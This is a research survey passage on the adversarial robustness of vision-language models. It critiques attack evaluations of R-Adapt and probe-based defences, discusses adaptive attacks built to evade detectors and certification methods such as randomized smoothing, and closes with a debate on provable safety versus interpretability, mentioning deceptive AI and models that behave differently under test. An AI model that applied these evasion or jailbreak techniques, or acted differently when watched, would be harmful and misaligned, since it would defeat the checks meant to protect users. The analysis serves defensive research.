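Both versions of R-Adapt keep most of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, a clear advantage over fine-tuning. Their robustness is less certain. Nie and colleagues emphasise the AutoAttack results, where the untrained version matches TeCoA and R-Adapt⁺ beats FARE by 4.4 points. Under the basic attack, however, the untrained version is 9.2 points behind TeCoA, and R-Adapt⁺ is level with FARE.

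A refined attack such as AutoAttack should normally do at least as much damage as the basic one, and it does against TeCoA and FARE. Against R-Adapt it does less damage than the basic attack, so the AutoAttack figures overstate R-Adapt's robustness. Nie and colleagues don't explain the difference.

R-Adapt was tested against several other standard attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, but the paper reports none designed to defeat it. The paper also doesn't state whether the attacks calculated their gradients through the added blur and anchor. If the gradients came from ordinary CLIP instead, the attacks would have been aimed at a different model from the one they had to fool.

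R-Adapt⁺ also works in models with a decoder. Under a stronger attack (ε = 16/255), LLaVA's accuracy on questions about 300 photographs rose from 22.6% to 79.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 37.9% to as much as 73.8%. LLaVA reached 79.4% only with an anchor trained at the same strength as the attack, and its accuracy was 36.3% with an anchor trained at 4/255.

### The claim that the decoder decides

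Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corrupted but Correct* that the decoder largely determines whether an attack succeeds. If so, changes to the encoder wouldn't help much. They altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe a coconut, and used the logit lens to follow the rank of the word "coconut" through the model.

Just before the decoder, the attack had raised the rank of "coconut" both for images that later fooled the model and for those that didn't. At the last decoder layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the images that fooled the model, but 1,580 places lower for the others. The researchers conclude that the attack corrupts all images about equally in the encoder, and that the decoder then amplifies or suppresses the effect.

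Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and it comes from one model and one target phrase. A bigger problem is that they called an image resistant if an earlier attack on the encoder alone had not worked well enough. The encoder therefore helped to determine which images counted as resistant, so the comparison can't show that the decoder determines the outcome. The corruption before the decoder also differed between the groups, since "coconut" rose by 5,724 places for the images that fooled the model and by 3,619 for the resistant ones.

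The paper also reports that "coconut", as the second word after "A", ranked 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with and without the attack. This figure shouldn't be relied on, because an error that kept the image from influencing the measurement seems more likely than the researchers' interpretation, that the ranking is a fixed property of the model. It would be surprising if 200 different photographs had no effect on the ranking, and the model mentioned coconuts for 38 of them.

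Arokiaraj and colleagues expect defences in the visual part of the model to be insufficient. R-Adapt⁺, a defence of this kind, roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy under attack, but the decoder may still influence which attacks succeed. Researchers could test this directly by patching image tokens from an altered photograph into a run on the original, one decoder layer at a time.

### Attacks designed for the defence

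A defence can be less effective against an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP that uses a probe to detect altered images. With this defence, accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% when the attack ignored the detector and 27.2% when the attack was also designed to avoid detection. The defence still helped in the second case, since accuracy without it was 0.3%.

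Adaptive attacks also need careful tuning. When the researchers put ten times as much weight on avoiding the detector, accuracy under attack rose to 34.7%. If they had tried only that setting, they would have overestimated the defence's accuracy by 7.5 points.

Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify against an adaptive attack, which they argue isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to choose written words. But an attacker can try many variations and keep the ones that work without using gradients. In the tests of R-Adapt, an attack on pixels that searches this way lowered ordinary CLIP's average accuracy from 69.8% to 17.6%.

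Knowing the mechanism can help an attacker too. Hufe and colleagues point out that someone could design images to draw more attention from the heads they identified. Their defence removes those heads, but other heads might carry enough information about the written word to mislead the model. The experiments show only that this didn't happen often with the text used.

Even a well-tuned attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If it fails on 57% of images, the share that are truly robust, meaning that no permitted change would make the model misclassify them, may be anywhere from 0% to 57%. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. At ε = 4/255, most of these can be set to nine different levels, which gives more than 10^100,000 possible images. A certificate would have to cover all of these, while an attack tries only a tiny fraction.

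It's harder to define what a certificate should cover for typographic attacks, because a note on an object can change some pixels from white to black, which far exceeds any small limit on how much each colour value can change.

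## Can understanding a mechanism guarantee robustness?

A robustness certificate proves that a property holds for everything within a stated distance of a starting point, such as every image close to the photograph of two bananas. The property doesn't have to be the model's answer.

Researchers have certified three different things:

- **The model's answer.** It stays the same for every input in a region.
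- **A circuit's agreement with the model.** The circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input in a region.
- **The stability of a circuit search.** The search selects the same components after small edits to its set of examples.

Only a certificate for the model's answer guarantees that it won't change, for example from "two" to "three". The other two certificates concern the explanation, and drawing conclusions about the model's behaviour from them requires a further argument.

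### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove something about a model is to run it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a task small enough for this. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

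The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to. For the sequence 5, 12, 60, 9, nearly all the attention goes to 60, so the model outputs 60.

This explanation means a proof doesn't have to check most of the sequences. Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right about 5, 12, 60, 9 if it is right about certain simpler sequences. These contain only the largest number (60), the last number (9) and at most one other. Checking the simpler sequences therefore covers the rest.

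Even shorter proofs simplify parts of the model and replace whatever the simplification leaves out with the value that would lower accuracy most, rather than with the average, as mean ablation does. The real model must therefore be at least as accurate as the proof's estimate. The table shows the average accuracy that each type of proof guarantees.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
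|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without "mean+diff" | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantee falls only because the shorter proofs involve less checking.

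The last two rows differ by one trick. Suppose a logit is the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number y. Finding the minimum of each term separately is quick, but one minimum may occur at y = 3 and the other at y = 50, and no input can have both values. If the second term depends mostly on y, researchers can move its average for each y into the first term. The remainder then varies little, so minimizing it separately adds little error. Researchers have to know how the terms behave to see that this will help.

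The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small parts of the computation that the explanation doesn't cover. One direction describes the attention scores almost completely, since it is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers approximated each underlying matrix by a single direction and assumed that the leftover errors combined as badly as possible, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

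For example, suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. A model with a margin of 3 would nearly always be right, but a worst-case proof would fail unless it could show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation.

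The problem would probably be much worse in a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues' transcoders leave an error at each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, and nobody knows how those errors interact. The statement to prove would also be harder to write down, because nobody could list all photographs and count the model's right answers.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A neural network verifier checks whether every input that satisfies one condition leads to an output that satisfies another. It calculates limits on what each layer can produce, and if these are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the standard file formats can refer to only one network at a time. Comparing a circuit with the full model therefore takes some extra work.

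Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, solve this by placing the model and a copy of the circuit side by side as one larger network. Both parts receive the same image, and the verifier checks the difference between their outputs. A circuit C is "input-robust" if

| f_C(z) − f_G(z) | ≤ δ for every image z in the region

Here f_G is the full model's output, f_C is the circuit's output with all other components fixed (at zero in the experiments), and δ is the tolerance. Each logit in the circuit's output has to be within δ of the full model's at every point in the region. For example, if the full model gives a digit a logit of 8 at some point and δ is 2, the circuit has to give it a logit between 6 and 10 there.

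A "patching-robust" circuit must instead stay faithful on a fixed image when the removed components take any values they would have on some image in the region. The check runs the full model on a second image from the region and passes the removed components' values to the circuit's copy of the model. This addresses the complaint that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the replacement values, at least for values that arise within the region.

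To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try removing components one at a time. They accept a removal only if the verifier can prove that the outputs stay close. For comparison, they run the same search but check the outputs only on the example images. The networks recognise digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others.

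| Network | Components | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Most ordinary circuits match the model on the example images but not throughout the regions around them, even though these regions allow each colour value to change by only 0.001 to 0.015. Keeping a few more components usually fixes this. However, the certified search takes minutes for a network with as few as eight filters, while the ordinary search takes less than a second.

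The certificates also cover very little, since each circuit applies only to inputs close to three particular images. When MNIST pixels could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which hardly simplifies the network. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 keep 65.6 of 72 filters on average.

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small their circuits are, though the guarantee depends on the definition of "minimal". Suppose component A gives the right answer, B adds 5 to it and C subtracts 5. This circuit is "locally minimal" because removing any one component gives a wrong result, even though removing B and C together leaves the answer correct. In a "subset-minimal" circuit, no group of components can be removed without making the result wrong. A "cardinally minimal" circuit is the smallest of all those that work.

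The one-at-a-time search is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components never breaks the agreement. Adding B to A breaks this rule. Hadad and colleagues prove that the rule holds when a circuit must pass both robustness tests together, provided the replacement values cover the whole input region and can be combined in any way. Without this rule, opposing components like those Ahmad and colleagues describe in text models could make a circuit look smaller or larger than it needs to be.

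### From the circuit's margin to the model's answer

If a circuit stays close enough to the model, a proof about the circuit also applies to the model. Suppose that, throughout a region, every circuit logit is within d of the model's. Let c be the circuit's logits, f the model's, a the circuit's answer and b any rival. In the worst case, the model's score for a is lower by d and its score for b is higher by d:

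f(a) − f(b) ≥ (c(a) − d) − (c(b) + d) = c(a) − c(b) − 2d

The model's answer therefore can't change if the circuit's margin exceeds 2d everywhere in the region. For example, if the circuit gives "two" a score of 5.0 and "three" a score of 3.5, the margin is 1.5. With d = 0.4, the model gives "two" at least 4.6 and "three" at most 3.9, so "two" still leads by at least 0.7.

The limit d has to hold for every logit, but Hadad and colleagues' main experiments bound only the logit of the correct class. Their circuits could therefore match the model's score for "7" while the model's score for "1" rises above it. They also bounded all ten logits in a test on MNIST, but with a tolerance of 4, and the circuits needed an average of 28.1 of the 31 neurons. At that tolerance, the argument works only if the circuit's margin is above 8.

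A bigger problem is the computation needed to prove that the circuit is close to the full model. The paired network contains the full model, so the verifier has to analyze the full model's behavior throughout the region. A verifier that can do this could usually check directly that the model's answer never changes. The circuit then helps people understand the certificate but doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce it.

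An explanation would save work if it made it easier to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit. One could add up the most that each removed neuron can contribute. But if 10,000 removed neurons could each shift a logit by 0.001, the total would be 10, far more than a margin of 1.5. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with noise.

Another option is to use the circuit instead of the model, so that only the circuit needs verifying. Shijo and colleagues' executable circuits can run on their own, although their error limit holds only on average over validation data. They would still be much too large for current verifiers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which improves these verifiers, tested a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters on 32-by-32-pixel images. Gemma-3-4B's image encoder alone has about 5,500 times as many parameters.

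### Certifying the circuit search

Méloux and colleagues found that a circuit search can return different circuits when researchers resample the examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. The method repeats a search 1,000 times, each time deleting each example with probability p_del. A component joins the final circuit if the evidence shows that more than a share τ of such searches would select it. If neither inclusion nor exclusion reaches this share, the method leaves the component out as undecided.

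The certificate states how many examples someone could add, delete or replace without reversing these decisions:

r = floor( log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del )

Replacing r examples can affect a search only if at least one of them survives the random deletion. The deletion removes all r with probability p_del^r, so the edits can change a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts with a share of τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula.

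With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, the result is 5. Five replacements can lower the vote by at most 0.41, to 0.54. Six could lower it by 0.47, to 0.48, which might flip the majority.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged within this radius, but their proof only rules out a component switching from "in" to "out". The method could still drop a component from the circuit as undecided. In the example, a component's share could fall from 0.95 to 0.54, which is still a majority but below the threshold.

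A large radius also requires deleting most of the data. For images, the researchers use p_del = 0.6, which gives a radius of only 1. For two tasks with the text model GPT-2 small, they use 0.99 and report radii of 42 to 59. With the 100 training prompts they describe per task, a search would use one prompt on average, and more than a third of the searches would use none. The vote across these searches can hardly depend on any particular prompt, which explains the large radius but makes it less impressive.

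The method does produce smaller circuits. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, the best certified circuits keep 34% of the components and reach 95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70% and 83% for the ordinary search. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits score 94%, while the full model scores 7%.

The last comparison is suspicious because a circuit that explains the model should fail where the model fails. Each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and the accuracy test uses only images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The results may partly show that removing components biases a circuit towards its own class.

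Even a perfectly stable circuit could be the wrong explanation. For example, a search that ignored the data and always returned the same 20 heads would have an unlimited radius. Anani and colleagues mention multimodal models as a possible extension but haven't tested any.

### Certificates that need no explanation

Randomised smoothing certifies a model's answer without any knowledge of its internals. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. A small change to the image shifts the whole collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the answer is safe within a distance of

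R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

p is a lower limit on the winning answer's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The distance is Euclidean, which means that it is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the colour values, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method works for models of any size because it only has to run them. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on a single clean image. It is also statistical, since p is estimated from a limited number of copies and has a small, known probability of being too high.

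Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied randomized smoothing to LLaVA 1.6 in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. Written answers don't fall into fixed classes, so a second model has to sort them, for example by meaning or by whether they are harmful. The researchers used prompts that ask for harmful content, which LLaVA normally refuses, and certified that no small change to the accompanying image would make LLaVA comply.

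Using 100 noisy copies of the image took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards, compared with about 38 seconds for 1,000 copies, but gave only about half the radius of 10,000 copies. One of the prompts examined in detail received no certificate because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images. The certificate also depends on the second model, which labels the replies, because a harmful reply that it labels harmless counts as harmless.

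The image hardly affects whether the model should refuse such a prompt, so the model can tolerate very strong noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of a colour value, would make small bananas hard to count, and a model that can't answer on the noisy copies can't get a certificate. Less noise would make counting easier but also shrink the certified radius.

### Attempts to certify more of a vision-language model

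Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image encoder's output, which is useful because many models share an encoder. They average the encoder's vectors over noisy copies and prove that an attack can't turn the average too far from the original vector:

cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

ε is the size of the attack. S measures how well the encoder tolerates noise and equals (1 + the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean vectors) / 2. If that average is 0.9, S is 0.95. For σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.25, the similarity is then at least 0.75.

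For CLIP, which classifies images by cosine similarity, such a limit can certify the predicted class. In a model with a decoder, it certifies only what enters the decoder. A change to an image token within this limit might still change the answer from "two" to "three". Knowing the decoder's mechanism could help if it showed that the answer depends only on certain directions in the token's vector, but someone would have to prove that the other directions don't matter.

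A user can also change the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies the image and text together. Separate certificates don't combine, because each assumes that the other input stays fixed. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies get the label "unsafe". Changing the image or the text alone might reduce this to 60%, which is still a majority, but changing both might reduce it to below 50%.

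Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels content as safe or unsafe. They used 400 memes whose image and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. They assumed an attacker could change the image within a fixed Euclidean distance and add a few tokens to the end of the text. They could certify 38% of the examples as robust with three added tokens and an image distance of 0.5, but almost none with five or more tokens.

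Among the 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the joint certificate allowed an average image distance of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 when only the image could change. When an attacker could replace any token instead of appending tokens, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. Changing one or two words can change whether the content is safe, so a larger guarantee might not be desirable.

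These distances depend on a very low threshold. The system labels a meme "unsafe" if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies get that label, and about four copies in 10,000 are enough to establish this with the required confidence. If half the copies get the "unsafe" label and σ is 1, the image distance is 3.9; with a majority vote, it would be zero. The low threshold makes it hard to get unsafe content past the filter, but the filter would also flag harmless content that occasionally gets the wrong label.

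Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on a modern graphics card, nearly all of it spent running the model. That might be acceptable for an audit but not for a filter that has to handle every post.

None of these methods certifies a full written answer, including the steps that lead to it. They either reduce the output to a label or certify only the encoder. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), it is still challenging to certify how models combine images and text, generate answers and follow instructions.

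### Whether pixel distance captures failures of reasoning

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much the content of two images differs. Brightening every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of about 39, yet most people would give the same answers about the brighter picture. Turning a traffic light of 10 by 10 pixels from red to green moves the image only about 14, but the answer to "Can I cross now?" has to change. Any distance limit large enough to include the first change also includes the second.

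With noise of σ = 0.5, a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies can certify a distance of at most about 1.6, even if all the copies agree, and certified distances are usually much smaller. By comparison, changing a single pixel from white to black is a distance of 1.73, and the limit of 4/255 per colour value that is common in tests of pixel attacks allows a total distance of up to 6.1.

A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer. If Gemma-3-4B answered "5" for every picture similar to the six-fingered hand, it would be perfectly robust in this sense. Many of the failures involving counting, false premises and missed hazards occur on ordinary images, without an attacker or a small change to the pixels.

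For counting, a more useful property to prove would be that the model gives the right number for every picture of a given kind. Checking this is feasible for simple pictures. Three identical dots fit into an 8 by 8 grid in 41,664 ways, and running the model on all of them would prove that it can count three dots there. Ten dots fit in about 150 billion ways, but an explanation of why the dots' positions don't matter could replace most of those runs, as Gross and colleagues' explanation did for sequences of numbers. Nobody has done this for a vision-language model, and the possible photographs of bananas can't be listed in the same way.

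Another option is to check the written reasoning. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system for medical reports, in which the model lists its findings from an image and then draws conclusions. Software translates the findings into logical statements, and a solver checks whether the conclusions follow from them under clinical rules. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules and clinicians corrected them.

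This catches a diagnosis that the findings don't support, which no pixel certificate would catch. It can't detect a finding that the model misread or invented, because it never compares the findings with the image. The proof also depends on the translation from free text, and the proof applies to what the model wrote, which may differ from the computation that produced the diagnosis.

### Proof or fallible evidence

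Some researchers think that advanced AI needs proofs despite these difficulties. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), argue that even a far more intelligent system can't get around a correct proof. Testing doesn't offer this protection against an opponent who searches for cases the testers missed. Proofs may be hard to find, but AI systems could search for them, and a short, simple program could check the result.

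Researchers could use interpretability tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, then verify the program instead of the network because it is easier to reason about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a general framework with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of complete certainty.

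On this view, the small networks in today's experiments are a starting point. Gross and colleagues showed that understanding a model can make a proof millions of times shorter, and verifiers have improved. If bridges and aircraft need safety margins that engineers can calculate, a system that could do more damage should have them too.

Others expect interpretability to provide useful evidence but no guarantees. Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor testing a model from the outside is likely to be highly reliable, but that interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. Interpretability methods leave unexplained errors, and showing that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism is much harder than finding one that it has.

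The strongest argument for this view is that fallible evidence is already useful. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced a missed hazard to the step where the model lost the information about it, and corrected about half of such errors, in models far too large to verify. Combining imperfect checks also helps. If two independent checks each miss 10% of failures, only 1% get past both. Proofs are also limited to the property they cover. A correct proof that a model is robust to changes within a set pixel distance doesn't show that it is robust to a note stuck to the object.

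The disagreement depends largely on whether someone is looking for the failures. The 1% figure assumes that the checks fail independently, but an attacker would look for inputs that defeat both. Averages are informative about ordinary mistakes, such as miscounting bananas, and a proof would add little there. They can be badly misleading when the model faces a capable attacker or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

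Proofs, however, can't yet provide the protection needed here. Certificates for the answers of vision-language models come from randomised smoothing, which doesn't use the mechanism. Certificates that do use it apply only to networks with a few dozen components or a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the proofs to assume typical rather than worst-case errors in the parts nobody understands. This might scale better, but the proofs would no longer protect against an attacker who can make those errors reinforce each other.
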